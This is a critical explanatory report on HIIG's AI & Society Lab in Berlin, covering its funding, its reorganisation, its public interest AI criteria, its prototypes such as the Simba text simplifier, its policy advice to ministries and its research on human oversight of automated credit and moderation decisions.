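# The AI & Society Lab of the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) and its research on governing AI

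## What is the AI & Society Lab, and who runs and pays for it?

The AI & Society Lab is a unit for research and exchange on artificial intelligence at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), a research institute in Berlin. HIIG founded the lab in January 2020 to bring researchers into contact with people from politics, business and civil society. The lab's central idea is public interest AI, meaning AI that people develop and use mainly to benefit society and that meets the lab's five criteria. On this view, the public interest is what a political community decides, through fair and open deliberation, is good for it as a whole. "AI for good" is a looser term that companies, governments and charities use for AI projects that they say help society or the environment.

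### The institute and its money

Three Berlin institutions founded HIIG in 2011: the Humboldt-Universität, the Berlin University of the Arts and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg joined them as a cooperation partner. Google provided the money and announced the initiative that July, according to The Next Web's *Google to fund new research into how the Internet affects society* (2011). Some of HIIG's own documents give 2012 as the founding year, probably because the institute entered the commercial register only on 28 March 2012. That date comes from its transparency report for 2024, *Transparenzbericht für das Geschäftsjahr vom 01. Januar bis 31. Dezember 2024* (2025).

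Google funded HIIG through a non-profit subsidiary, GFI gGmbH, and renewed its support twice. In September 2013 it guaranteed funding for 2014 to 2016, with an option for 2017 to 2019 (HIIG, *Institute for Internet and Society secures long-term funding*, 2013). In May 2019 GFI gave another €4.5 million. HIIG's research director, Jeanette Hofmann, said the donation would let the institute continue its research programmes and build an AI & Society Lab, and she called it GFI's concluding donation (HIIG, *Internet research in Germany supported by 4.5 Million*, 2019). So Google's money helped to start the lab, though HIIG gave no figure for the lab's share.

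It is a little unclear how far HIIG depended on Google by then. In the 2019 announcement, the institute said about half of its budget came from other funders and project grants. In a press release of 15 October 2025, HIIG (2025) described Google as its primary funder until 2023. Both statements can be true if the second refers to core funding, which keeps an institute open between projects. The 2023 end date looks right, because HIIG (2025) still described Google's funding as ongoing in its transparency report for 2023 and called it only "initial" in the report for 2024.

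The October 2025 press release announced replacement funding for HIIG of €4 million from the Joachim Herz Foundation, Stiftung Mercator and the Foundation Science and Democracy. It was the first time three foundations had jointly funded the institute as a whole. The Mercator and Science and Democracy contracts run from October 2025 to September 2029, according to HIIG's *Research Report 2025*. If the Joachim Herz contract is the same length, the grant comes to about €1 million a year. HIIG also raises around €3 million a year in grants for particular projects.

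The foundations' grant does less for the lab than the headline sum suggests. HIIG tied the money to realigning three areas of research: democracy and knowledge, law and new technologies, and entrepreneurship. It described AI and society as an existing area that completes the set. The lab's research therefore seems to rest mainly on project grants, and two of them dominate. For 2025 HIIG listed €358,827 for Impact AI, which develops a method for assessing AI projects, and €357,592 for Human in the Loop, a study of human oversight that the lab shares with a group of legal researchers. Together they make up about 30 percent of the €2.4 million in the institute's funding table. (The column carries the heading "Funding 2024", but Impact AI only began in January 2025, so the heading is probably a leftover.)

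Google also has a seat in the institute's governance. The Stiftung Internet und Gesellschaft, a foundation, has backed HIIG since 2015 and is its sole owner. In 2024 the foundation's supervisory board had seven members: one from each of the three founding institutions, three from elsewhere in academia and public life, and one from GFI. GFI's representative was Sabine Frank, Google's director of government affairs and public policy for Germany, Austria and Switzerland. HIIG's *Structure and organisation of the institute* still lists a GFI representative on the board.

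One seat in seven does not give control of the board, and board members take no instructions from the bodies that send them. HIIG's *Financing* explains that the research agenda is set not by the board but by the research directors, who hold posts at academic institutions, and that an international advisory board reviews their choices. The connection is still relevant because the lab's researchers now examine "AI for good" projects, and HIIG named Google and Microsoft among the companies that fund such programmes.

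HIIG is a small institute that had about 50 employees in 2019. The average for 2025 was 38, according to its annual accounts, *Jahresabschluss zum Geschäftsjahr vom 01.01.2025 bis zum 31.12.2025* (2026). At the end of that year, 11 people worked there full-time and 20 part-time, student assistants included, according to its transparency declaration, *Selbstverpflichtung Initiative Transparente Zivilgesellschaft (ITZ)* (2026). Many projects finished in 2025, which may account for part of the drop.

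### Why HIIG set up a lab

The lab opened just before the pandemic, and HIIG had to postpone the launch party. HIIG instead published an interview, *5 Questions for the AI & Society Lab* (2020), in which Theresa Züger, the lab's head, and Wolfgang Schulz, one of HIIG's research directors, described their goals for the lab.

Schulz complained that there had been "much talk about ethical high-level principles" but that people who build and use AI had few ways of putting them into effect. His example was explainability, which is how far the people concerned can get a useful account of why an AI system reached a decision. A principle that AI decisions must be explainable doesn't specify what the explanation should contain. Telling someone which artificial neuron "flipped over" is accurate but rarely helps, and Schulz wanted the lab to find out which explanations do help.

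Züger had a different complaint, which shaped more of what followed. In her view, the ethics debate mainly addressed developers and the organisations that employ them, as though they decide what AI becomes. She wanted to treat AI as a political matter that concerns all of society, and to open the discussion to everyone the technology affects. She proposed the public interest as the concept for doing this, and meant it to cover everything from AI's social consequences to its technical and interface design.

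When the interviewer asked for success criteria for the first two years, Schulz said he would judge the lab by how well it created new connections, for instance between non-governmental organisations and technical AI experts. He also hoped it would help make ethical principles work in practice. Züger's aim was to develop and establish the public interest perspective. Neither gave a number, which is normal for a research unit two months old but makes the criteria easy to meet. An outsider can check whether the lab has connected NGOs with engineers, but not whether it has made enough connections to count as a success.

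HIIG already had research programmes, but Schulz and Züger said they chose a lab because they wanted something more experimental. They argued that AI research needed new topics as well as new ways of passing on knowledge and working across disciplines, and they wanted practical research in constant exchange with partners outside the university. Foundations, technical institutes, civil society organisations, start-ups and technology companies could all apply to become partners, provided that both sides cared about the same socially relevant question.

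### The reorganisation of 2025 and 2026

In its first years, the lab carried out its own research projects and ran workshops, games and public events to share the results. In the *Research Report 2025*, published that December, HIIG still listed the lab as one of its three research groups, next to one on innovation and entrepreneurship and one on law and the internet. HIIG also ran three broad research programmes alongside the groups.

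That report was the last in the old format. HIIG wrote that a process of transformation had begun "towards the end of the year" and that the details would follow in 2026. Other dates narrow this down. The new foundation contracts started on 1 October 2025, and the press release two weeks later already named four areas of research. By the spring of 2026 the new arrangement was in place on the institute's website. HIIG's *Our Research* (2012), a web page that the institute last revised in May 2026, lists four research focuses:

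- Democratic Change and Knowledge
- Innovation, Entrepreneurship and Society
- Societal Values, Transformation and Artificial Intelligence
- New Technologies and the Future of Law

Each focus is meant to develop an "engagement lab", a place to test ways of producing knowledge with outsiders and turning it into something they can use. In May 2026 only two existed, the AI & Society Lab and a Digital Governance Lab.

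The lab has therefore given up one of its two jobs, research, to the focus on Societal Values, Transformation and Artificial Intelligence, which HIIG's press release and 2026 transparency declaration call "AI and Society". The lab is now that focus's space for exchange and experiment. The focus appears to be the old lab's research side under a new name. Züger leads it, and most of the former staff listed on its web page held posts at the AI & Society Lab.

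HIIG's *Societal Values, Transformation and Artificial Intelligence* describes three lines of research. One covers what people in debates about sustainability expect AI to do for the environment, and where those hopes conflict with other goals. Another covers how the public interest can serve as a standard for developing and governing AI. The third covers NGOs, associations and foundations that try to shape AI themselves, for example in climate action or education. Three projects are under way: a review of research on AI and gender inequality, a pilot through which HIIG joins an international network of centres for building AI skills and capacity, and Impact AI.

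HIIG's page *AI & Society Lab* presents a card game, the AI Compass, that researchers developed with citizens and experts to show which AI systems are already in use. It also features an open-source demonstration of how face recognition works, a set of small magazines on fairness in AI for teachers, students and professionals, a world map of public interest AI projects, two software prototypes, and a set of recommendations for German ministries. Most of these came from research projects that ended before the reorganisation, so for now the lab mostly presents earlier work, alongside workshops, public events and media formats.

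Impact AI straddles the change. It began in January 2025 as a project of the lab and now belongs to the research focus.

### The people

Züger has led the work from the beginning. She wrote her doctorate on digital civil disobedience and then worked on a German government report on civic engagement, so she came to AI from political theory and civil society. Her earlier title was head of both the AI & Society Lab and the research group Public Interest AI, according to Deutscher Stiftungstag's *Dr. Theresa Züger*. Today she is head of research for the whole focus and the contact person for the lab.

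Schulz connects the lab to HIIG's leadership. He is one of the institute's research directors and sits on the executive board of the foundation that owns it. He also works at the University of Hamburg and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research. He was already working on automated decisions before the lab existed, and in 2018 he co-wrote an expert report on how Europe's data protection law deals with them. Daniela Dicks, who published the 2020 interview, was the lab's co-lead and spokesperson and has since left.

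Hadi Asghari is an associated researcher and Züger's closest collaborator on public interest AI. They edited a special issue on the subject for the journal *Internet Policy Review* in 2024 and the proceedings of a workshop in 2025. Asghari was also first author of a 2022 primer on explaining automated decisions. The primer addressed the question Schulz had raised two years earlier, and its 13 authors included Schulz, Züger, Dicks, Judith Faßbender and Freya Hewett.

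Faßbender, now an associated researcher, worked with Züger on the 2022 study that led to the recommendations for the ministries. Hewett, a former researcher, studies how to simplify German texts, the task of one of the prototypes. The other prototype helps fact-checkers find claims worth checking. Sami Nenno, an associate, does related research and has analysed how German fact-checkers work and what kinds of false news people notice.

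The newer staff work mostly on assessment. Laura State, a postdoctoral researcher, has a background in explainable AI. In 2025 she and two colleagues published a framework for using explanations to detect bias in AI systems, and she presents Impact AI at conferences. Lena Winter, a researcher, organised a workshop with Züger and State in October 2025 on the impact, costs and futures of AI. Züger, State, Winter and Freia Kuper, another researcher, make up the core team, and there are also two student assistants.

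### The main projects

The table lists the projects for which Züger's team had outside funding in 2025 and the earlier study for the ministries. Most of the lab's older results came from three completed projects. Public Interest AI produced the prototypes, "Artificial intelligence, explained in human terms" produced the card game, and The Ethics of Digitalisation dealt with turning ethical principles into practice.

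| Project | Years | Funder | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civic Coding study | Published 2022 | German environment ministry | How the state can support public interest AI |
| Human in the Loop? | 2023–2027 | Stiftung Mercator | What people can contribute to automated decisions, e.g. on loans |
| Strengthening Digital Skills through Micro-Credentials | 2024–2025 | GIZ, Germany's development agency | Short courses in digital skills, with partners in Bangladesh, India and Vietnam |
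| Impact AI | 2025–2029 | VolkswagenStiftung | What AI projects do for sustainability and the public interest |

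## What does the lab mean by AI in the public interest, and what happened when it built some?

In 2020 Züger complained that the AI ethics debate mainly addressed developers. She and Asghari developed this complaint into a theory in *AI for the public* (2022). They agree with most of what ethics guidelines ask for, such as fairness, privacy and accountability, but they object that a list of principles doesn't settle how to put them into effect or who has the right to decide. The guidelines also rarely address whether anyone should use AI for a given task at all. Züger and Asghari therefore start from the procedure by which people choose, build and check a system, and they use theories of the public interest to define a good procedure.

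### What public interest theory adds

Theorists have never agreed on how to find out what is in the public interest. The simplest answers define it as what most people want or what everyone's interests have in common. The philosopher Virginia Held examined such answers in 1970 and found none satisfactory. She argued that an interest is more than a want, because people who appeal to an interest also claim that they can justify it. These claims can conflict, so she concluded that talk of the public interest makes sense only where a political system can decide between them.

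Barry Bozeman, a scholar of public management, came to a similar view in 2007. He defines the public interest as whatever best serves the long-run survival and well-being of a public. This definition gives a general direction but doesn't settle particular questions. Bozeman thinks what is in the public interest varies from case to case, and even within one case as conditions change.

Bozeman takes his method from the philosopher John Dewey, who wanted citizens to approach public problems in a scientific spirit by looking into the facts, listening to opponents and accepting that their own preferences may rest on a mistake. Dewey expected this discussion to change people's preferences, whereas voting adds up the ones they already have. He knew that propaganda, secrecy or money can mislead a public, but believed that a democracy would correct itself as long as it stayed open.

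Züger and Asghari combine procedure with a principle of equality, which they take from the legal scholar Mike Feintuck. He studied how British and American courts and regulators have used the concept of the public interest, and concluded that it should protect equality among citizens against dominant interest groups. Since AI systems also affect people who are not citizens, Züger and Asghari extend this protection to everyone, based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

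Critics have called the public interest too vague to be useful since at least 1908. Züger and Asghari reply that the same objection would rule out the concepts of justice and democracy, and that some vagueness lets each generation redefine the public interest. Their reply seems right as a defence of the concept, but it helps less with a set of criteria, because people who apply criteria need to know when a project has met them.

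### The five criteria

A project first needs a public justification. The people who want to build the system must explain to their fellow citizens how it would help with a particular problem and why it is better than the alternatives, including those without AI. Their reasons must rest on something the public has already accepted, such as a constitution, a law or a widely shared goal. Profit cannot be the main purpose, which excludes many commercial "AI for good" projects even if they do some good. Züger and Asghari admit that nobody can fully know in advance whether AI is the best solution, so they ask for a best-effort answer.

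Equality means more here than unbiased output. Züger and Asghari give the example of Facebook's news feed, where an algorithm that showed misinformation to all groups equally would be technically unbiased but still undesirable. A project has to show that it does not undermine equality or human rights, and ideally that it advances them. That includes asking who gains power from the system and whether disabled people can use it. The code should be open source as far as possible, so that others can check and reuse it.

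The requirement of deliberation and co-design follows from the theory. If a public can only find its interest by discussing it, no team of developers can determine that interest alone, however skilled or diverse. The team must work out whom the project affects and let those people influence the design. Public meetings, surveys, interviews and online documentation with a direct contact can all help. If a system predicts city traffic, for instance, both the planners who use it and the road users who could lose out when the city changes need a say. Züger and Asghari warn against "participation washing", where an organisation consults people for show. They also concede that turning the results of a consultation into software is hard and needs more research.

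Technical safeguards cover data quality, system accuracy, privacy and security. They also matter for the justification, because there is no longer a reason to have a system that intrudes on people's privacy and doesn't deliver what its makers promised.

Openness to validation means that outsiders can check how the system works and whether it achieves its purpose. Ideally, the code and data are open. A project that cannot publish them, for example for privacy reasons, should offer another way to check. Citizens also need a direct channel to someone who can change the system or shut it down. Züger and Asghari see such checks as the underlying reason for explainability, so explanations should help people judge the system as a whole.

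The list has changed slightly. In 2022 it included environmental costs under equality, as a matter of fairness between generations. By December of that year the research group had made sustainability a sixth criterion, according to HIIG's *When does an AI serve the public interest?* (2022). *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) returned to five criteria and treated sustainability as a separate concept of equal rank.

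### Two cases: SyRI and Project Connect

Züger and Asghari applied the criteria to two systems. One was SyRI, which the Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs used from 2014 to 2019 to detect benefit and tax fraud by combining many sources of data on citizens. Several NGOs sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the system because it violated the right to private and family life.

UNICEF's Project Connect maps schools and their internet connections. An image-recognition model searches satellite images for buildings that look like schools, and other tools regularly measure the connections. When Züger and Asghari wrote, the project had added accurate locations for 23,100 schools in eight countries. The table follows their assessment.

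| Criterion | SyRI | Project Connect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public justification | Fails: fighting fraud is a legitimate aim, but the system did not succeed in detecting it | Passes: the data supports access to education, and other ways of mapping would take more resources |
| Equality | Fails: the ministry targeted mainly poor neighbourhoods | Passes: the data can help to extend internet access and education |
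| Deliberation and co-design | Fails: parliament discussed it briefly, and citizens and NGOs had no part in the design | Partly passes: governments and companies take part, but the role of affected citizens is unclear |
| Technical safeguards | Fails: the ministry disclosed little, and the data protection authority had serious concerns | Passes: it has rules for protecting children's data, and expert mappers check the results |
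| Openness to validation | Fails: the ministry kept details secret | Passes: the tool and the data are open, and the team published a peer-reviewed paper |

SyRI shows why it helps to look at a system separately from its aim. Neither the judges nor the NGOs disputed that detecting fraud is in the public interest. Züger and Asghari hypothesize that if the ministry had involved researchers and civil society in the design, it would have scrapped SyRI earlier or built something very different.

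The two cases illustrate the criteria, as Züger and Asghari say, but they are weak tests of them. A court had already struck down SyRI, so Züger and Asghari did not need the criteria to find fault with it. For Project Connect, they relied on the project's documentation and answers from its team. The figure of 23,100 schools also measures how much the project has mapped, and a mapped school can go years without getting a connection.

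### Who is the public, and what if the criteria conflict?

Züger and Asghari follow Dewey in defining the public as the people whom something affects indirectly but seriously. For an AI system, they include its users, the people whose data was used to train it, and everyone affected by decisions that follow from it. This definition is broad and hard to apply. For Project Connect, it would include pupils and parents in eight countries, who have no common parliament or forum. Züger and colleagues accept that a public can range from a region to the whole world, but someone still has to draw the boundary for each project. Usually that will be the project team, whose judgement the deliberation was supposed to check.

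Züger and Asghari also don't rank the five criteria. They describe equality as the most important goal, but this doesn't help much when openness, for example, gets in the way of a system's purpose. The Dutch government argued that this was the case with SyRI, because fraudsters could exploit the system's details if it published them. The court disagreed, though the argument might be sound in another case. Margaret Warthon proposes a way to handle such conflicts in the special issue of *Internet Policy Review* on AI and the public interest. According to the summary in Züger and Asghari's (2024) *Introduction to the special issue on AI systems for the public interest*, officials who restrict access to the logic of an automated decision should have to reduce the burden on the people affected and show that the restriction is proportionate.

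A project could also follow the procedure and still do harm, because people can deliberate in good faith and be wrong, as Dewey knew. The equality criterion should block some bad outcomes, and validation should reveal others later, but someone then has to force a correction. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) argues that the public therefore needs ways to contest decisions outside voting and deliberation. Such contestation requires the capacity to organise, a separation of powers and access to independent information. SyRI supports this argument, since both houses of parliament had approved it and it took NGOs and a court to stop it.

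Another paper in the special issue shows that a project with a public purpose can cause harm even without a profit motive. Maria Alejandra Nicolás and Rafael Cardoso Sampaio used government audit reports to study how Brazil's social security institute automated decisions on benefits. The institute became more efficient, but the system also automatically denied claims and created barriers for people with few digital skills, which hit the most vulnerable hardest.

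Other critics worry about the term. In Züger's *Interview with Ulrike Klinger and Philipp Hacker* (2024), the two professors warn that "public interest AI" could become a marketing label, because profit and the public interest conflict. The risk is real, since organisations use the term for different things. AIAL's *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest* distinguishes public institutions that build their own AI, "AI for good" projects, and attempts to make existing systems less biased. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *How digital public goods can help unlock the public interest potential* concedes that there is no precise agreement on a definition.

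Züger and colleagues reply that the public interest is a "regulatory idea" that guides decisions, not a status that anyone can verify or a label for good behaviour. They want to make a project's procedures visible so that others can debate them. This fits the theory, but it is hard to publish criteria and a list of examples without creating something like a label, and HIIG has not always avoided doing so. In 2022 it recommended its definition to decision-makers as a way to test whether and how far a system serves the public interest. In 2025 its *Artificial intelligence with purpose* presented HIIG's own text simplifier as an example of a public interest AI tool.

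The harshest criticism in the special issue concerns the conditions under which companies produce AI. Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses argue that a few companies control the environments in which AI services are produced, and that regulators should examine those environments. Rainer Rehak goes further, arguing that sustainable AI cannot exist under today's conditions. If they are right, a small project can meet all five criteria and still depend on an industry that meets none. Züger and Asghari invited both pieces and described themselves as somewhat more optimistic.

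The issue, which also contains six research papers and three interviews, is the best evidence of how other scholars use the concept. Most contributors wrote about regulating mainstream AI, including facial recognition by the police and the EU's voluntary codes for lower-risk systems. Züger and Asghari's work concerns systems built for a public purpose, which they call a niche. So other scholars seem to have adopted the general idea more widely than they have used the five criteria.

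### Simba, the text simplifier

The Public Interest AI research group ran from October 2020 to September 2024 with funding from the Federal Ministry of Education and Research. It set out to develop a usable concept of public interest AI and try it out in software. By the end it had produced 23 publications, two prototypes and one finished doctoral thesis, with two more due in 2025, according to Züger's final report, *Abschlussbericht "Public Interest AI"*.

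Freya Hewett's doctoral project led to Simba, which the group released in September 2024. It consists of a web app, which simplifies German texts that users paste in, and a browser extension, which summarises web pages in simpler language. Both run on Llama-3, a Meta language model that is now well out of date. The team trained the model further on its own examples of simplified text.

In HIIG's *From theory to practice and back again* (2024), Hewett assesses Simba against the group's criteria. The justification is strong, because about 12 percent of German-speaking adults in Germany can read and write simple sentences at most, and the group found that public bodies' websites often use language that excludes many people. Hewett also considers simplifying the bureaucratic processes themselves, as an alternative without AI, but thinks simpler texts are worth having anyway.

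The project was only partly open. The team published its code, its models and part of its training data. But Meta disclosed little about how it trained Llama-3, so outsiders can check only what HIIG added. Hewett would have preferred a fully open model, but the team put quality ahead of openness because Llama-3 gave better results than the others she tested.

Participation was the weakest point. The team consulted researchers with experience of disability and discrimination at the start, and later exchanged ideas with organisations and potential users. Hewett writes that the cost and the complexity of the design work would have made a more participatory process difficult. She proposes that justification, safeguards, validation and collaboration should apply to every project, while expectations about participation and sustainability should depend on the project's size.

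This is reasonable practical advice, but it weakens the theory considerably. Züger and Asghari had argued that no team can determine the public interest by itself, and this holds for small teams too. Perhaps the better conclusion is that small projects need forms of deliberation that require few resources, such as a few interviews with people who struggle to read German. The 2022 paper already allowed for these and left open how much deliberation is enough.

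The team evaluated Simba in-house and annotated the results itself, partly to ensure fair working conditions. Neither Hewett's article nor the final report gives any scores. HIIG's *Simba* page still offered the app and the extension in August 2026. Few people seem to have installed the extension. Mozilla's store showed 13 Firefox users and no reviews for HIIG's *Simba Text Assistant* in December 2025, and Chromeboard's *Simba Text Assistant*, a third-party listing, shows 33 users on Chrome. These figures exclude the web app, which may well have more users.

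### The claim-spotting tool

The other prototype helps fact-checkers find possible misinformation on the messaging service Telegram. Sami Nenno developed a theory of which statements count as claims to truth, and published a dataset for training models to recognise them. The tool uses a language model to filter messages, and fact-checkers can then investigate the results.

The group had originally intended to work on image recognition with Wheelmap, a map of wheelchair-accessible places, but changed the topic after a doctoral researcher left. Its new partners were newsrooms, mainly the broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Newsrooms are the obvious people to consult about a tool for fact-checkers, but by Dewey's standard the public also includes the people whose messages the tool flags, and Züger mentions no consultation with them.

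Züger gives no accuracy figures for this tool either. The group put it on its website and planned to develop it further with Deutsche Welle. It had applied for funding for a follow-up project on misinformation and was still waiting for an answer when she wrote the report. It is unclear whether any newsroom now uses the tool regularly.

Züger acknowledges that the group could have evaluated and developed both tools more intensively with partners. The new partners could not start until June 2024, four months before the end of the project. She had asked in March for an extension at no extra cost, but the funder refused in July. HIIG then gave up almost €60,000 in blocked funds intended for partners outside academia. Outsiders had so little part in the prototypes at least partly because the partnerships came too late to use money that was already in the budget.

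In the special issue, Züger and Asghari observe that many public interest projects never get beyond the prototype stage, because public funding ends after a few years and funders expect the market to take over. Their own tools had a similar problem. Züger has also written about a longer-term aim of working for five years to make public interest AI a real alternative to purely commercial projects, which would require tools that outlast their research grants.

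### Design patterns, the world map and the workshops

Judith Faßbender's doctoral project addresses the difficulty that Simba ran into. She borrows design patterns from architecture, where they are templates for solving recurring problems. HIIG's *Public Interest AI* describes the goal as a catalogue of patterns for participatory governance, which would help data projects involve people in decisions about who can access data and how to use it. Faßbender also reviewed the literature on why and how projects invite participation. Her thesis was one of the two still unfinished when the funding ended, so the group had to build its prototypes without the catalogue.

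The world map went online in December 2022, together with an index of organisations in the field. It draws on a larger dataset that the team compiled until the end of 2024. The researchers searched their professional networks and ran keyword searches, checking the top 20 results and following links two levels deep. They recorded 14 attributes for each project, such as its location, technology and profit orientation, and two people matched each project to at least one of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

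HIIG calls this collection the most comprehensive it knows of, but not a representative sample. It was still publicly available and growing in May 2025. Projects appear on the map only if they complete a detailed questionnaire, and 34 had done so by the time the research group ended. For the dataset, the team checked projects it found through its networks against a minimum definition of public interest AI, which is much less demanding than the five criteria. A project's presence on the map is therefore little evidence that it meets those criteria.

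The group also tried to build a research community. It held half-day workshops in 2023 at a German AI conference in Berlin and an internet research conference in Philadelphia, instead of holding its own closing conference. The German workshop became an annual event. The second one took place in Würzburg in September 2024. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Public Interest AI* (Asghari and Züger, 2025) contains its six peer-reviewed papers, on subjects from modelling public health to generating satellite images.

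## What has the lab advised governments and argued in public?

Work on the lab's two prototypes stopped in 2024 because their funding was short-term. Züger's team had described this problem to the federal government two years earlier. The environment ministry had commissioned a study of public interest AI for Civic Coding, an initiative it ran with the labour and family ministries. *Civic Coding* (Züger, Katzy-Reinshagen and colleagues, 2022) summarised the results and made 16 recommendations.

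### The Civic Coding study

The team interviewed 20 experts and examined ten projects, including a digital beehive for protecting honeybees, a tool that predicts when city trees need water, and another that searches consumer contracts for clauses that may be unfair. Three projects came from each ministry's area of responsibility, and the tenth cut across them. The team chose projects whose aims and progress made them promising sources of good practice. This is a sensible way to collect ideas, but without failed projects for comparison, it can't show what makes a project succeed.

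Many of the ten projects built on existing resources, such as a parent organisation, a large dataset or an established forum. Several also kept in close contact with the people who would use the system. The experts complained of difficulties, which the team sorted into 27 challenges. Small organisations often lacked servers and technical staff. Grants covered only part of the cost, and established institutes found it easier to apply for them than new initiatives did. Benjamin Seibel, the head of CityLAB Berlin, thought that volunteers could hardly manage AI development.

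An expert from the Mozilla Foundation warned against producing yet another open-source AI tool that is abandoned within a year because a doctoral student built it and nobody planned for its use afterwards. The warning closely fits Simba, the lab's text simplifier, although HIIG has kept it online.

The experts also disliked the term AI, which they found vague. They preferred to start from a problem and then look for a technology that suits it. So the first recommendation to the ministries behind the AI initiative was to avoid restricting funding to AI. Züger and colleagues point out that a strict AI requirement would have put funding for some of their own ten cases in doubt.

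The recommendations ask five kinds of things of the state:

| What the state should do | Main recommendations |
| --- | --- |
| Change how it funds projects | Drop the requirement that projects be new, support fewer of them for longer, and pay for data upkeep, documentation, maintenance and follow-up work |
| Provide infrastructure | Give projects free access to trustworthy existing services, such as code repositories or a cloud, and have a central public body run them |
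| Offer advice and contacts | Help with business models, grant applications and data ethics, and bring new initiatives together with established organisations |
| Share decisions | Publish a long-term strategy, explain what the ministries mean by the public interest, and give civil society a real say |
| Learn more itself | Build up expertise on AI and public interest technology in the ministries |

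The funding advice is the most convincing part because it responds to a specific failure, which the team calls "pilot graveyards". The team also recognises that a rule can backfire. For example, funders could require every project to make its results reusable, but projects mostly fail to do so because nobody pays for the extra work. The main weakness is that many of the experts work in the field and would benefit from more generous funding. They may still be right, but the study doesn't compare these projects with other uses of public money.

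Züger, Faßbender and Kuper spoke at a Civic Coding event of the labour ministry in October 2022, according to HIIG's *Theresa Züger*, so the ministries had a chance to hear the advice. It is harder to show that the ministries acted on it. Civic Coding now offers advice for projects, an accelerator that helps put them into practice, and an online community and marketplace where people can look for partners. The OECD calls the network the central hub for promoting such projects in Germany.

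These services match the recommendations on advice and contacts, but the ministries may well have introduced them anyway. According to iRights.Lab's *Civic Coding*, the ministries launched the network in 2021, a year before the recommendations appeared. Most networks of this kind offer advice and contacts. These are also among the cheaper recommendations, and it is unclear whether the ministries adopted the expensive ones, such as paying for maintenance.

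### What must a person be told about an automated decision?

The lab's other main subject for policymakers has been automated decisions. *What to explain when explaining is difficult*, a 2022 HIIG primer by Asghari and colleagues, covers the "meaningful information" that people should receive about such decisions.

That phrase comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The rule applies when a company or authority makes a decision about someone solely by automated means and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The person is then entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved, and about the decision's significance and likely consequences for them. If the decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, they can also demand that a human review the case, give their own view and contest the result.

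Schulz's complaint about useless explanations matters in practice because the regulation doesn't define "meaningful". A rejected loan applicant, for instance, needs to know which facts counted against them so they can correct an error or change their situation.

The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in February 2025, in a case about a customer who could not get a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The judges held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer can understand. A complex formula is not enough, but the company could explain how far different data would have changed the result.

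The Ethics of Digitalisation, a completed project, was broader. HIIG describes the project's aim only in general terms, as finding answers to conflicts between ethics and digitalisation.

### When does a human check help?

Because an explanation is of limited use if nobody can change the decision, regulators often require a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in an automated decision or checks it. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) note in *Crediting Humans* that researchers know little about how such checks work in practice. Schulz leads the project Human in the Loop?, which set out to study this in four fields, starting with consumer credit. The team held workshops on lending in April 2024 and January 2025 and wrote a report for the financial sector, *Human in the Loop im Feld der Kreditvergabe* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025).

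Automation makes lending decisions less dependent on a bank employee's mood or personal impressions, but a system can only use the information its designers gave it. HIIG gives the example of an applicant whose income has suddenly dropped because of parental benefit. A strict rule might reject this person, while an employee would see that the drop is temporary and could also consider other collateral, such as a house. *Crediting Humans* adds the handling of such special cases to the roles that earlier researchers had identified. It also proposes broadening the "resilience" role, in which people keep a process working when the automated part fails.

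A human check seems most useful when the employee knows something relevant that the system doesn't, and has the time and authority to act on it. It becomes a formality when the employee sees only a score, or always has to justify rejecting the system's recommendation but never accepting it. Even a careful employee will then usually confirm what the system suggests.

European data protection authorities already distinguish between these situations in their guidance on the GDPR. Under it, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Otherwise a company could escape the rules by having someone click "approve". In December 2023 the Court of Justice closed a related gap in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on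 it heavily.

The second case study covered content moderation on social media, where people and software together decide which posts to remove. Based on the two completed studies, HIIG reported in 2025 that many systems include some form of human oversight in their design, but that whether it works depends less on the technology than on whether the institution is accountable and leaves people room to intervene. A regulation that only requires a human reviewer wouldn't secure either condition.

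More human involvement doesn't necessarily improve decisions. An employee who can make exceptions for parental benefit can also make exceptions for people they like, which brings back the bias that automation was supposed to reduce. To find out which effect is larger, a bank would have to compare how loans turned out when employees overruled the system and when they followed it. HIIG sensibly recommends targeted use of human judgement and examining the algorithms for distortions, but it leaves the bank to decide which cases need a person.

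The team also worked with experts from academia, industry and civil society on a code of conduct for content moderation. It sets out obligations for designing semi-automated systems and is meant to protect the autonomy and safety of everyone involved, including the moderators. The researchers presented the project's results to the Digital Services Coordinators of ten EU member states. These national authorities help enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. This is probably the project's most direct chance to influence regulation so far, but HIIG doesn't report what the authorities did with the results.

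A third case study, on automated cockpit systems in aviation, began in 2025. The project may have moved since the reorganisation. The research focus on AI no longer lists it among its projects, and Daniel Pothmann, who works on it, now belongs to the focus on new technologies and law.

### Women and AI

In the summer and autumn of 2020, the lab held four roundtables, on the internet of things, inclusive AI, sustainability, and women. It held the last one on 13 October with the European Commission's Representation in Germany. That roundtable led to a position paper, *Diversity as a Future Factor*, based on contributions from 20 people from academia, industry, politics and civil society. According to HIIG, they called for more diversity in AI development, and particularly for more women to help design and build AI.

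The lab's staff later worked on the subject abroad through a project called Women* in Tech. In 2023 and 2024 Züger, Sarah Spitz, Katharina Mosene and others published position papers on women in the technology sector in Mexico, Ecuador, Cambodia and Mauritania. They wrote the papers for discussions with local participants. The discussion in Mexico took place at the Ministry of Economy in May 2023, and another took place in Mauritania's capital, Nouakchott, that November.

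The research focus is now preparing a study for the federal family ministry, which now also covers education. The study reviews research on AI and structural gender inequality, and identifies problems, research gaps and policy options. HIIG was due to present the first results on 2 November 2026 at a panel that the ministry held alongside Germany's Digital Summit. The panel was titled "AI needs women" and focused on women as designers of AI, according to HIIG's *Paneldiskussion*.

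The main demand has therefore hardly changed in the six years since the roundtable. The evidence behind it may improve, because a review of research can examine which measures are likely to work, not just what 20 people at a roundtable want.

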